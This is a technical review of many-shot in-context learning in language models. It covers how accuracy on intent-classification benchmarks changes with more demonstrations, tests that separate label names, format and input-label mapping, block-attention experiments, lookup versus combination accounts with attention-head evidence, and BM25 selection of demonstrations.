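*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) tests whether attention to demonstrations can lower accuracy, though only in few-shot prompts. On a classification test, a quantised Llama 3.3 70B was 58.3% accurate without demonstrations and 55.9% with them. When the researchers blocked the last token's attention to the demonstrations but left them in the prompt, accuracy rose to 59.3%. The demonstrations' content was therefore lowering accuracy, not the prompt's length. The differences are small,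 and this is a different problem from having thousands of demonstrations compete. Nobody appears to have run the same test on a many-shot prompt where accuracy falls.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Most of the scores in the tables above come from older models. The only models from 2025 are Qwen2.5-7B-1M and Qwen2.5-14B-1M, both released that January. With more demonstrations, accuracy fell for one and rose for the other. A model built for very long inputs could therefore still lose accuracy on these datasets in early 2025, although a closely related model could avoid the loss.

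A newer curve comes from *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which reports HELMET scores for Evon-Base, a base model published in October 2026:

| Task group | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot classification | 59.2 | 71.7 | 78.6 | 81.8 | 81.7 |
| Recall | 95.9 | 81.4 | 57.0 | 37.3 | 14.0 |

Evon-Base's classification accuracy rose by more than 22 points and then levelled off without falling. Over the same prompt lengths, the model almost lost the ability to find a particular item. Evon-Base appears to be an extended version of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) gives recall scores identical to Evon-Base's for its own version of that model. Since Evon-Base is a fairly small base model, its curve is weak evidence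 about the strongest instruction-tuned models.

Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) further trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to copy relevant passages from the prompt before using them. On HELMET's many-shot classification tasks, the resulting models average 64.1% and 69.7%, up from 3.0% and 41.7% for the original models with the same prompts. The further training included Banking-77, which is one of the HELMET tasks. The averages cover all prompt lengths, so we can't tell from them whether accuracy falls at the longest one.

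Recent studies do find that adding demonstrations can lower accuracy when the demonstrations are worked solutions to reasoning problems. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that going from 8 to 400 demonstrations lowered accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 86.3% to 82.3%, and that many-shot prompts led to more answers in the wrong format. Accuracy hardly changed on a set of easier mathematics problems.

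In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random demonstrations with longer, retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer retrieved demonstrations, so that the prompt was as long as it had been with the random ones, brought accuracy back to about 68.1%. In a further test, accuracy first improved as the prompt got longer, then fell below its level with no demonstrations.

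Those results show that long prompts still lowered accuracy in late 2026, and that length can be the cause even when the demonstrations are good. They don't show that the same happens on Banking-77 or Clinic-150, where each demonstration is one short text and a label. We can't infer that from the models whose accuracy fell in 2024 either, because two versions of GPT-4o behaved so differently within three months.

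## Do extra demonstrations teach the label names or the task?

A demonstration gives a model three pieces of information. Suppose a Banking-77 prompt pairs "My physical card is not working" with "card not working". The pair shows that a label with this exact name exists. It shows the output format, a short label with no explanation or reply to the customer. It also shows part of the mapping from inputs to labels, namely which label goes with this kind of complaint. Any of the three could raise accuracy as demonstrations accumulate.

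Researchers often distinguish "task recognition", which is working out what kind of task the prompt contains, from "task learning", which is learning the task's mapping from inputs to labels. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) links the two to different attention heads, the parallel copies of a model's attention mechanism. A model could therefore be good at one and bad at the other.

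Changing the decoding or the demonstrations can separate the three:

| Change | What it does | What a rise in accuracy would then mean |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | Rules out invalid labels | The model chooses better among valid labels |
| Repeated demonstrations | Shows the format again without new examples | Seeing the format more often is enough |
| Random labels | Keeps names and format but destroys the mapping | Names and format are enough |
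| Numbers or letters as labels | Removes the meaning of the names | The model learns the mapping from the demonstrations |
| Flipped labels | Gives the names the wrong meaning | The prompt's mapping overrides the usual one |

Random labels barely lower accuracy in some cases, as Min and colleagues found, but later research showed that this doesn't hold for every task and model size (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*). Testing with random labels can also hide a model's use of the mapping from inputs to labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), two small models did only slightly better with correct labels than with random ones, but much worse when every label was wrong, so they must have been using the mapping. One likely reason the first difference was small is that random labels are sometimes right (half the time if there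 are two possible labels).

In translation from English to Bemba, at least, showing the format over and over does almost nothing. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the same 25 examples to fill prompts of up to 1,000 examples, the translations hardly improved, but they improved a great deal with up to 1,000 different examples.

### Label names

A model that doesn't know the label names may invent its own, and constrained decoding prevents this.

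If the model always takes the highest-scoring token, constrained decoding changes only the invalid answers. The tokens of a valid answer already had the highest scores, and adding the same constant to every permitted token leaves them on top. Therefore

constrained accuracy = free accuracy + u·r

where u is the share of invalid answers under free decoding and r is the share of those that become correct under constrained decoding. The difference between the two accuracies, u·r, measures what the model loses by not knowing or not reproducing the names. It should shrink as the prompt shows more of them.

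Bertsch and colleagues found that the Llama-2 models' curves had much the same shape with both methods. Llama2-80k's average gain of 36.8 points was measured with constrained decoding, so none of it can come from the model learning to avoid invalid labels.

Names may still contribute to that gain in another way, because the model probably gives a higher score to names that appear in the prompt and is therefore more likely to choose them. But this can only help until every name has appeared, and Llama2-80k kept improving on Banking-77 long after that.

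Bertsch and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B on Clinic-150 without the constraint. If the 151 labels are equally common, the smallest prompt, with 50 random demonstrations, includes the right label for 28% of test items, while 500 demonstrations include it for 96%. Learning the label names can therefore explain part of the early rise in accuracy. But the models kept producing fewer invalid labels after accuracy had levelled off, so by then not knowing the names was no longer what limited accuracy.

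Under free decoding, accuracy equals (1 − u)·v, where u is the share of invalid answers and v is the accuracy on valid ones. If accuracy stays the same while u falls, v must fall too. In a hypothetical case where accuracy stays at 88% while u falls from 8% to 2%, v falls from 95.7% to 89.8%. The simplest explanation is that the models had mostly invented labels for queries they couldn't classify, and once they knew the real names, they gave those queries a real but wrong label.

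### Output format and instruction tuning

A base model can learn a simple output format from very few examples. Yen and colleagues tested this on a task that asks for one value from a long dictionary of random identifiers. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B returned the right value 77.3% of the time without demonstrations and 98.0% with two. The instruction-tuned version scored about 96% with or without demonstrations, so two demonstrations made up for the base model's lack of instruction tuning.

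The same base model did surprisingly badly on Banking-77 in Upasani and colleagues' test. With 70 shots per class and the same kind of prompt, it scored 35.9%, while the instruction-tuned version scored 82.3%. With one to five shots per class, the base model scored close to chance. Upasani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning matters for interpreting both the instructions and the demonstrations, and lets a model learn from fewer examples.

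Base models did far better on the same dataset under constrained decoding. Llama2-80k reached 88%, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 91% in a test by Xiao and colleagues. Their prompts had about 90,000 tokens, roughly as many as Upasani and colleagues' prompts at 50 shots per class, so prompt length is unlikely to have caused the low scores.

Free decoding alone doesn't explain the low scores either. Upasani and colleagues took their data from LongICLBench, where the base model Llama2-32k reached 77.2% with five examples per label, apparently also under free decoding. Their own base model was near chance at that prompt size.

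The remaining explanations are conjecture. The prompt may have suited only the instruction-tuned model, for example by relying on an instruction that the base model ignored. Or the base model may have given the right label but kept writing, as base models tend to do, and the scoring may have rejected the extra text. If the base model's valid answers were as accurate as the instruction-tuned model's, its score of 35.9% would mean that about 56% of its answers were invalid. Publishing the share of invalid answers, or repeating the test with constrained decoding, would show whether they explain the gap. Until then, the 46-point gap is weak evidence that base models learn the mapping less well.

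Instruction-tuned models can also get the format wrong. Yen and colleagues read Claude 3.5 Sonnet's outputs and found that it often answered a question directly when it should have given a label. This is an easy mistake on TREC, where every input is a question. A model that responds to "What cathedral was Thomas Becket murdered in?" with "Canterbury" scores zero because it hasn't given a label, even though its answer is correct. This can't have happened often in prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, where Claude did well on the many-shot tasks. It may explain some of the fall at 128,000 tokens, but the researchers don't say how often the mistake occurred at each prompt length.

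### Numbers instead of names

Label names carry information of their own, so a model that has never seen a TREC demonstration can guess that a question starting with "Where" belongs under "location". Yen and colleagues chose numbered labels for HELMET, which remove this help, to test whether a model can learn a new task instead of relying on what it learned in training.

Yen and colleagues build each prompt in rounds, each containing one example of every label in random order. They test on 500 items spread evenly over the labels. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets, in percent, for four instruction-tuned models whose accuracy rose.

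| Model | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Change from 8K to 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaBeam-Mistral | 72.1 | 76.4 | 80.6 | 83.8 | 86.2 | +14.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.6 | 69.6 | 73.7 | 76.2 | 78.7 | +13.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.3 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 81.4 | 83.9 | +12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.4 | 80.4 | 81.8 | 83.6 | 83.2 | +4.8 |

ProLong, a model with eight billion parameters, had the largest rise in accuracy in HELMET's main results, from 69.1% to 86.5%. Some other models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lost accuracy in the longest prompts.

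Label names can't account for any of the gain when the labels are numbers. A model can only guess what a number means until it has seen a demonstration, and guessing would be right 4.4% of the time on average over the five datasets. From that baseline, Llama-3.1-8B did most of its learning in the first 8,000 tokens, gaining about 67 points, compared with 12.6 from the next 120,000.

The later gains involve more than learning which number belongs to which category. A model that could already tell all 77 banking intents apart would need only one example of each to learn their numbers. At 8,000 tokens, the prompts hold roughly two to seven examples per label on the four datasets with many labels, and Llama-3.1-8B still gets 29% of the items wrong. To improve from there, it has to distinguish the categories more accurately or pick out the right number more reliably, and HELMET's scores don't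 separate these two.

Numbered labels also don't remove all of the model's prior knowledge. It can still recognize a message about a lost card and distinguish a question about a place from one about a person. The demonstrations only have to attach numbers to distinctions the model can often already make.

### Labels with the wrong meaning

Agarwal and colleagues went further and gave familiar labels the wrong meanings. They used Financial PhraseBank, a set of sentences from financial news labelled negative, neutral or positive, and tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with about 8 to 2,048 demonstrations. There were three versions of the labels:

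| Version | Negative sentence | Neutral sentence | Positive sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | negative | neutral | positive |
| Flipped | neutral | positive | negative |
| Abstract | A | B | C |

The flipped version isolates the mapping from sentiment to label. A model that knew the label names and the format but kept the labels' usual meanings would give valid answers, but would score 0% if it judged every sentence's sentiment correctly.

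With few demonstrations, accuracy was much lower for flipped and abstract labels than for the default ones. As demonstrations were added, accuracy for both rose steeply and came close to that of the default labels. Agarwal and colleagues plot these curves without printing most of the values, but they report that accuracy with labels unrelated to sentiment rose by 18.2 points between 32 and 2,048 demonstrations, an average of about three points per doubling. The largest prompt gave the best result.

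As demonstrations were added, the probability that Gemini gave to its chosen label rose steadily with default labels. With flipped labels, it first dropped, then rose sharply and levelled off. This would be expected if the model were weighing the labels' usual meanings against the new ones, because a few demonstrations would cast doubt on the usual meanings without establishing the new ones. Agarwal and colleagues similarly suggest that a small number of demonstrations leads the model to apply the wrong skill.

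Flipping the labels takes many demonstrations, and most of them go towards overcoming what the model learned in training. Three labels can be matched to three sentiments in only six ways, so a learner with no preference among them could find the right match from two or three clear examples.

Smaller models can also learn flipped labels, but the evidence is mixed:

- In Bigelow and colleagues' version of the sentiment test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned the flipped labels but needed substantially more demonstrations than on their other tasks, where 128 were enough.
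- In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, every model tested learned flipped labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech, including models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights.
- *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models cannot flip their labels. Its tests include sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another.
- *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the start. In-context learning alone did very badly, and fine-tuning did much better.

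The second and third results conflict, and it is hard to say why because the tasks and models differ. The navigation task is harder than the sentiment task because the model has to follow the steps and then reverse its answer, and a mistake at either stage gives the wrong label.

### How much of the rise remains?

Adding demonstrations raises accuracy more when the label names give the model no help. In Agarwal and colleagues' test, the default labels gave far higher accuracy than abstract ones at the fewest demonstrations, but only slightly higher accuracy at the most. Familiar names therefore make the gain from extra demonstrations look smaller than it would be if the model had to learn everything from the demonstrations.

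The same probably holds for the five classification datasets, although HELMET reports only numbered labels, so we can't measure the difference directly. With the original names and constrained decoding, Llama2-80k's best accuracies average 86.4%. MegaBeam-Mistral reached 86.2% with numbered labels and free decoding. The models, prompt lengths and test items all differ, but the comparison gives no evidence that meaningful names add much with thousands of demonstrations.

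A test that excludes the model's other knowledge requires a task without language. Agarwal and colleagues gave Gemini lists of 64 random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and used a linear rule to sort the lists into two classes. Accuracy rose by 21.0 points between 4 and 512 demonstrations per class, then fell slightly. They tested on 250 lists, so the standard error of each score is at most 3.2 points, and the rise is much larger than sampling error would explain.

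They saw a larger gain, 36.4 points between 16 and 8,192 demonstrations, on a task where the model was given a string of 20 zeros and ones and had to say at each position whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. This is weaker evidence of learning from scratch, because the labels "Odd" and "Even" hint at the rule.

Demonstrations can thus teach a mapping that the model can't infer from label names or knowledge of language, but this takes many more demonstrations. Gemini needed hundreds of examples per class to gain 21 points at sorting lists of numbers into two classes. On HELMET's texts, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% with two to seven examples per label on most of the datasets, even though the labels were arbitrary numbers. Much of that speed must come from the model's existing knowledge of the texts.

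## Does the model look up similar examples or combine them all?

Extra demonstrations could help a model in two ways. Under the lookup hypothesis, the model finds the demonstrations most like the test item and copies their label, so adding demonstrations makes a close match more likely. Under the combination hypothesis, the model works out a rule from all the demonstrations together, such as how to tell a failed top-up from a reversed one, and adding demonstrations makes the rule more exact.

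We can't determine from the shape of the accuracy curve whether the model looks up similar examples or combines them all. Suppose one training example in 200 is close enough to a given test item to settle its label. A random prompt contains at least one such example 5% of the time with 10 demonstrations, 39% with 100, 92% with 500 and 99% with 1,000. Lookup alone could therefore produce a long rise that flattens, but the model could also produce that curve by combining all the examples into a rule that improves with more data.

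It is more informative to take something away from the model, because the hypotheses predict different losses:

| Change | Lookup predicts | Combination predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the most similar demonstrations | A large loss | About the same loss as removing any others |
| Keep only the most similar demonstrations | Little loss | A large loss |
| Stop demonstrations from attending to one another | Little loss | A large loss, if the model builds the rule while it reads the demonstrations |

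A model can also do something in between. For example, every demonstration could vote for its own label, with a weight that depends on its similarity to the test item:

score of label c = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ)

The numerator sums over the demonstrations with label c, and the denominator sums over all demonstrations. The similarity of demonstration j to the test item is sⱼ, and τ sets how fast the weight falls as similarity falls. When τ is very small, only the most similar demonstration affects the prediction, but as τ grows very large, all demonstrations count equally and the prediction is always the most common label. Attention weights have the same form, so a model could easily compute this kind of vote.

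### Block attention

Bertsch and colleagues tested the last prediction in the table with block attention, which restricts the demonstrations that each demonstration can draw on. With 500 Banking-77 demonstrations, it works as follows:

1. The researchers divide the demonstrations, in prompt order, into ten blocks of 50.
2. Each token may attend to earlier tokens in its own block, to the whole first block and to the two blocks just before its own. A demonstration in block 9 can draw on blocks 1, 7 and 8 and the earlier part of block 9, but not on blocks 2 to 6.
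3. All other tokens get an attention weight of zero, in every layer of the model.
4. The test item attends to all 500 demonstrations as usual.

The model therefore receives the same demonstrations in the same positions as with full attention. The only change is which earlier demonstrations each one can attend to directly. Bertsch and colleagues compared this pattern with stricter ones on Llama2-80k. The last column of the table, which is not in the paper, gives the share of demonstration pairs in which the later one can attend directly to the earlier one.

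| What each block can attend to | Accuracy (%) | Direct links kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before it (full attention) | 80.0 | 100 |
| Itself only | 18.7 | 10 |
| Itself and the previous block | 51.2 | 28 |
| Itself and the first block | 62.2 | 28 |
| Itself, the first block and the previous block | 75.1 | 44 |
| Itself, the first block and the two previous blocks | 77.5 | 58 |

The least restrictive attention pattern keeps 97% of the accuracy of full attention. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that a model can process the demonstrations without long-range attention between them, and that many-shot prompts help mainly because the test item can attend to more relevant examples.

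Missing information can't explain why isolated blocks score as low as 18.7%. Llama-2 reached 56.4% with 100 ordinary demonstrations, so even two of the ten blocks should be enough for a far higher score. A likelier cause is the attention sink. Attention weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the prompt is relevant, and in most models it goes to the first few tokens. If every block starts afresh, the prompt may contain ten such sinks instead of one, all receiving attention from the test item.

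Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison on all five datasets, using Llama2-32k with 800 to 1,150 demonstrations in blocks of 50. Accuracy is in percent.

| Dataset | Full attention | Itself, first and two previous blocks | Itself and first block | Itself only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 93 | 91 | 24 | 21 |
| TREC-fine | 76 | 76 | 17 | 15 |
| NLU | 86 | 82 | 27 | 6 |
| Banking-77 | 81 | 80 | 34 | 2 |
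| Clinic-150 | 85 | 80 | 33 | 2 |

The pattern with two previous blocks again comes close to full attention, and its largest loss is five points, on Clinic-150. The pattern with only the first block does much worse here than in the other experiment (34% against 62.2% on Banking-77), possibly because the prompt has 16 blocks instead of ten. Xiao and colleagues report that this pattern works well only with fewer than four blocks.

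### Block size and the number of blocks

Bertsch and colleagues also varied the block size, using Llama2-32k on Banking-77. Blocks of 50 demonstrations were enough to reach 95% of the accuracy of full attention. With fewer than ten demonstrations per block, accuracy was close to zero, although the test item could still attend to every demonstration. Evidently, demonstrations are useful only when there are some others in the same block, but the number needed is small.

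Keeping the block size fixed while adding blocks separates the effect of the number of demonstrations from the effect of how well the model processes each one. With about ten or more demonstrations per block, adding blocks raised accuracy greatly. With smaller blocks, using many did worse than using one. So once each demonstration has enough context, most of the gain comes from adding more demonstrations. This would happen if the model looked up similar examples, but also if it took a similarity-weighted vote over many demonstrations.

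Zou and colleagues object that block attention may have an unfair advantage in such comparisons because it gives the model access to more demonstrations. This objection applies when many blocks are compared with a single block, but not to the 80.0% and 77.5% in the first table, which come from the same 500 demonstrations.

### What block attention can't rule out

Block attention limits direct links between distant demonstrations, but information can still travel through the blocks in between. In one layer, block 4 draws on block 2. In the next, block 6 draws on block 4, which carries some information from block 2. After four layers, information from block 2 can reach block 10, and a Llama-2 model of this size has 32 layers. The 77.5% result therefore shows that the model can do without direct long-range attention, but distant demonstrations may still influence one another.

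When each block can attend only to itself and the first block, the later blocks can't relay information to one another. Accuracy fell by 18 points under this pattern. Some of the loss could come from cutting off the relayed information, and some from using an attention pattern the model wasn't trained on. Training the model on the pattern before testing it would help separate the two effects.

The restriction is also fairly mild in the 500-demonstration test, where 58% of the direct links remain. It becomes stricter in longer prompts because each block still reaches only three others. With 2,400 Banking-77 demonstrations, about 14% of the links remain. At that length, Xiao and colleagues measured 89% accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 91% under full attention, even though they also let the test item attend to only the 30% of blocks most relevant to it. Relaying information from block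 2 to the last of the 48 blocks would take 23 layers. A 32-layer model could do this, but needing so many layers makes it less plausible that the model refines a rule from one end of the prompt to the other.

Block attention tests whether the demonstrations have to be combined with one another before the test item attends to them. Even a perfect version of this test would not rule out combination at the end, because the test item always attends to every demonstration, so the model could still combine evidence from hundreds of them at that point.

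### Signs that neighbouring demonstrations matter

Two other experiments by Xiao and colleagues suggest that processing demonstrations together does improve accuracy. In the first, they chose individual demonstrations for each test item and either processed them afresh as one prompt or reused keys and values stored from an earlier, larger prompt. The test item saw the same demonstrations both times, but many of the stored keys and values had been computed using neighbouring demonstrations that were no longer included. Reusing them lowered accuracy by three to four points. In the second, the researchers chose whole blocks of demonstrations, which keeps most neighbours together, and the loss was at most two points.

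The other experiment put similar demonstrations in the same block instead of filling blocks at random. Accuracy on Banking-77 fell from 82.0% to 69.6%. It also fell by seven points on TREC-fine and five on NLU, but hardly changed on TREC and Clinic-150. Swapping a tenth of the demonstrations between blocks raised Banking-77 accuracy to 74.0%. If each demonstration worked alone, grouping similar ones should have done no harm and might even have helped, because the blocks chosen for a test item would contain more close matches. A demonstration may be easier to use when the model has processed it next to contrasting ones, although choosing blocks of near-identical examples could also leave out labels that the test item needs.

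In the first version of their paper, however, Bertsch and colleagues sorted the demonstrations by label, so that most blocks contained only one or two labels and couldn't show where one label ends and another begins. Block attention still did about as well as full attention on the same sorted prompt. They took this as evidence that the model doesn't learn boundaries within blocks and then combine them.

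This result is less reliable than the later ones. The first version describes blocks that attend only to themselves, and reports that blocks of 50 recover 95% of full accuracy on Banking-77 with Llama2-32k. But in Xiao and colleagues' test, the same model scored 2% with isolated blocks of 50, so the first version probably doesn't describe its experiment quite accurately.

The wording of the conclusion also changed. The 2024 abstract credited most of the gain to attending to similar examples "rather than task learning". The later abstract drops that phrase and says only that the gain doesn't come from processing many examples together. The narrower wording fits the evidence better, since a model can learn a task by weighing many demonstrations as it answers. But the body of the later version still favours lookup.

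### Removing the most similar demonstrations

Models can look up an exact match in the prompt. Bertsch and colleagues put the test items themselves into the prompt, along with their correct labels. With 250 such demonstrations, Llama2-32k gave the right label 98.9% of the time and Llama2-80k 97.9%, averaged over Banking-77 and Clinic-150. This doesn't show that the models rely on lookup for new items.

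Zou and colleagues measured how much models rely on similar demonstrations. At each prompt length, they removed either the 10% of demonstrations most similar to the test item or the 10% least similar, and compared the scores. They judged similarity with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. Their sample learning ratio averages the result over seven prompt lengths, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens:

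sample learning ratio = (1/7) Σₗ (score without the least similar 10%) / (score without the most similar 10%)

Here l stands for the prompt length. If a model scores 84 without the dissimilar demonstrations and 70 without the similar ones, the ratio at that length is 1.2. A ratio of 1 means that similar demonstrations are worth no more than others. (A model that ignored all the demonstrations would also get 1.)

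Banking-77, Clinic-150 and TREC with fine labels had high ratios across the six models in this test. On most other kinds of task, such as mathematics and summarisation, the ratio was close to 1. Zou and colleagues used this difference to separate similar-sample tasks from all-sample tasks.

A more direct test used Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B on Banking-77 and Clinic-150. With only the most similar 10% of the demonstrations, both models did almost as well as with the full set, and at 64,000 tokens the scores converged. With only the other 90%, performance was clearly worse at every length.

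But 10% of a long prompt is a lot of demonstrations. At 64,000 tokens, the full set holds about 2,700 from Banking-77, so the most similar tenth is about 270. If all labels are equally common, each has only 35 examples in the full set. The 270 could include every example of the right intent, with room for those of six or seven related intents. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model copies the label of the single best match or works out the boundaries between a handful of confusable intents.

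### Is it the example or its label?

Another problem is that removing the most similar 10% of demonstrations may remove nearly every example of the correct label, which would also hurt a model that combined all its demonstrations. Short prompts have the same problem. A 1,000-token prompt holds about 42 Banking-77 demonstrations, so the correct label usually appears once or not at all. When it does appear, its only example is likely to be among the four that the researchers remove.

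This is why Zou and colleagues also replaced the most similar demonstrations with the least similar ones that had the same labels. The ratio for this control is

(score with the original demonstrations) / (score with the replacements)

They tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 models on prompts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. They compared texts using both BM25, which relies on shared words, and a sentence-embedding model, which relies on meaning. With both measures, the ratio stayed higher for classification than for other tasks, so missing labels explain only part of the original effect.

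The control may overstate the value of similarity, because the least similar examples of a label are often unusual, and in Banking-77 some are mislabelled. The control would put such examples into the prompt, so some of the loss in accuracy may come from adding bad demonstrations rather than removing good ones. Random examples with the same label would be a fairer replacement.

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* compares similar and dissimilar demonstrations on Banking-77. For each test question, the researchers used an embedding model to rank the training questions by similarity of meaning, then built one prompt from the most similar questions and another from the least similar. The similar demonstrations worked better at every prompt size, on average across five models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families.

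This supports lookup less strongly than it seems to, because the study doesn't describe any control for labels. It used at most 128 demonstrations, and Banking-77 has about 10,000 training questions, or about 130 per intent. The 128 questions least similar to a query about a stolen card will almost never include another about a stolen card. The prompt lists all the permitted labels, but even a model that combined demonstrations perfectly would usually have no example of the intent it needs.

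The result reversed on reasoning tasks, where similar demonstrations did worse than both dissimilar and unselected ones on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories. The paper's explanation is that two problems can look alike but need different methods. In its example, both problems involve right-angled triangles, but the retrieved solution relies on a fixed ratio between the sides that doesn't hold in the test problem. In Banking-77, by contrast, questions that look alike usually have the same label, so copying the label of a similar example works.

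### Attention heads that match and copy

The best-known candidate for a lookup mechanism inside the model is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes this as a two-layer process. If the prompt contains A followed by B, the first layer copies information about A into B's position. When A appears again, the second layer can use the new A to find B. This only works for exact repeats, and a new banking query rarely repeats an old one word for word.

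Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found heads that match by class instead. They studied three models with three to four billion weights, on prompts where made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar" stood for two classes of sentence, such as good and bad experiences. The process has three main steps:

1. About twenty heads in the middle layers attend from each label to the sentence before it and write that sentence's class into the label's position. The position then holds both the label and the class it goes with.
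2. When the model reaches the test sentence, it works out that sentence's class.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare this class with the classes stored at the labels, and copy the labels that match.

The head counts are for Qwen3-4B, the model Gao and Gao examined most closely. Other heads detect whether any label has appeared twice. If none has, the copying heads attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. About two dozen more heads reduce the influence of the most recent label, which would otherwise be too strong.

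To test this account, Gao and Gao changed parts of the prompt or the model and measured the effect on the log-odds of the right label over the wrong one. Log-odds of 2 mean the right label is about seven times as likely. Replacing the sentence in one demonstration with one of the opposite class, while keeping the label, lowered the log-odds by 2.87. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed them by only 0.08. Switching off twenty of the copying heads lowered them by 0.74, while switching off twenty random heads had almost no effect.

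So this mechanism does look things up, but by class and not by similarity to a particular sentence. It also combines, because each copying head spreads its attention over all the matching labels. Gao and Gao describe the share of a head's attention that goes to matching labels as

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + R)

Here N is the number of demonstrations, n is the number that match, L is the head's preference for a matching label over a non-matching one, and R covers the rest of the prompt, including the first token. With twelve demonstrations, the formula's prediction was within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B.

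By the formula, m should keep rising as matching demonstrations accumulate, but with 18 demonstrations it rose much less than predicted. One head gave 18% of its attention to matching labels when there were six and 19% when there were nine, so each label's share fell from 3% to about 2%. If the same holds in many-shot prompts, extra demonstrations of the right label don't make these heads copy it more strongly, but only spread the copying over more examples. That would still help if the model sometimes matches the wrong ones.

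The mechanism also fits the block attention results, since a label only has to attend to its own sentence to store the class. It fits Zou and colleagues' control less well, because replacing similar examples with dissimilar ones of the same label hurt performance, which shouldn't happen if only the class matters. This may be because 77 overlapping intents are harder to represent than two clear-cut classes, so the representations of two sentences with the same intent don't always match.

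This kind of lookup also depends on distinctions the model already makes. When the classes differed in something like the third letter of a word, information about the class never reached the labels, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao inserted that information by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Gemini 1.5 Pro probably had no existing way to tell apart two classes of random-number lists, so its 21-point gain at classifying them is hard to explain by this mechanism alone.

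### Attention heads that combine

Other heads appear to summarise the task instead of copying a label. These function-vector heads carry a compact description of the task to the position where the model answers. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares them with induction heads by replacing each head's output with its average, and concludes that function-vector heads drive in-context learning. This favours the view that the model combines its demonstrations, though the summary could equally come from only a few of them.

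*Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) reports an attention head that gathers information from successive demonstrations. In these prompts, a colon comes before every label. The head attends from each colon to the earlier ones and adds up what the model has stored there, producing an updated description of the task. Switching the head off lowered accuracy sharply. The paper suggests this process may partly explain why more demonstrations help, but doesn't test the idea by varying their number.

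Which heads matter most may also depend on whether the prompt contains the test item's label. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) tested prompts with four demonstrations. When at least one demonstration had that label, switching off induction heads did the most damage. When none did, switching off previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, did more damage. On Banking-77, the right label is usually missing from a short random prompt and almost always present in a long one. The model may therefore rely more on copying as the prompt grows. If so, results from few-shot prompts would understate the role of lookup in many-shot ones.

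Research on long inputs has identified retrieval heads, which copy tokens from a distant part of the prompt into the answer. Researchers usually find them by hiding a sentence in a long text, asking about it, and counting how many tokens of the answer each head copies. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that this method can miss heads that retrieve by meaning. On Banking-77, the model has to both match a query by meaning and reproduce the label exactly.

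Nobody appears to have traced any of these heads through a prompt with thousands of demonstrations and dozens of labels. Gao and Gao used at most 18 demonstrations and six classes, and most of their experiments used two classes. On Banking-77, researchers could measure how the test item's attention divides among the closest match, other examples of the same intent and examples of related intents. They could then switch off attention to each group in turn to see which groups the answer depends on.

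## Do the choice and order of demonstrations still matter at this scale?

Choosing suitable demonstrations for each test item improves accuracy greatly in short prompts but only a little in long ones. Randomly reordering the demonstrations also matters less as prompts grow. But grouping demonstrations by label can lower accuracy by more than 20 points, and this loss grows with the number of demonstrations.

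### Choosing demonstrations by shared words

Retrieval selection builds a separate prompt for every test item from the training examples most like it. Bertsch and colleagues mainly used BM25, the same word-matching formula as Zou and colleagues. In full, the score of a demonstration d is:

score(d) = Σ_w idf(w) · f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b·|d|/L))

The sum runs over the words w of the test item, f is the number of times w occurs in d, |d| is the length of d, L is the average length, and k and b are constants. The weight idf(w) is roughly ln(N/n), where n of the N demonstrations contain the word. Among 10,000 bank queries, a word found in 4,000 gets a weight of 0.9, and a word found in 20 gets 6.2. Bank queries are so short that few words occur twice, so the score is roughly the sum of the weights of the shared words. For "My card was stolen", a demonstration containing "stolen" outranks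 one that shares only "card".

Bertsch and colleagues first removed stopwords, common words such as "my" and "was". They compared the test item with the whole text of each demonstration, including its label, so "stolen" also matches the label "lost or stolen card". When too few demonstrations shared a word with the test item, they filled the rest of the prompt with randomly chosen ones.

On Banking-77, BM25 selection beat random selection by 51.5 points with one demonstration and by 4.9 points with 1,500. A single random demonstration has the same label as the test query only about 1.3% of the time, so BM25's early advantage probably comes in large part from including that label in the prompt.

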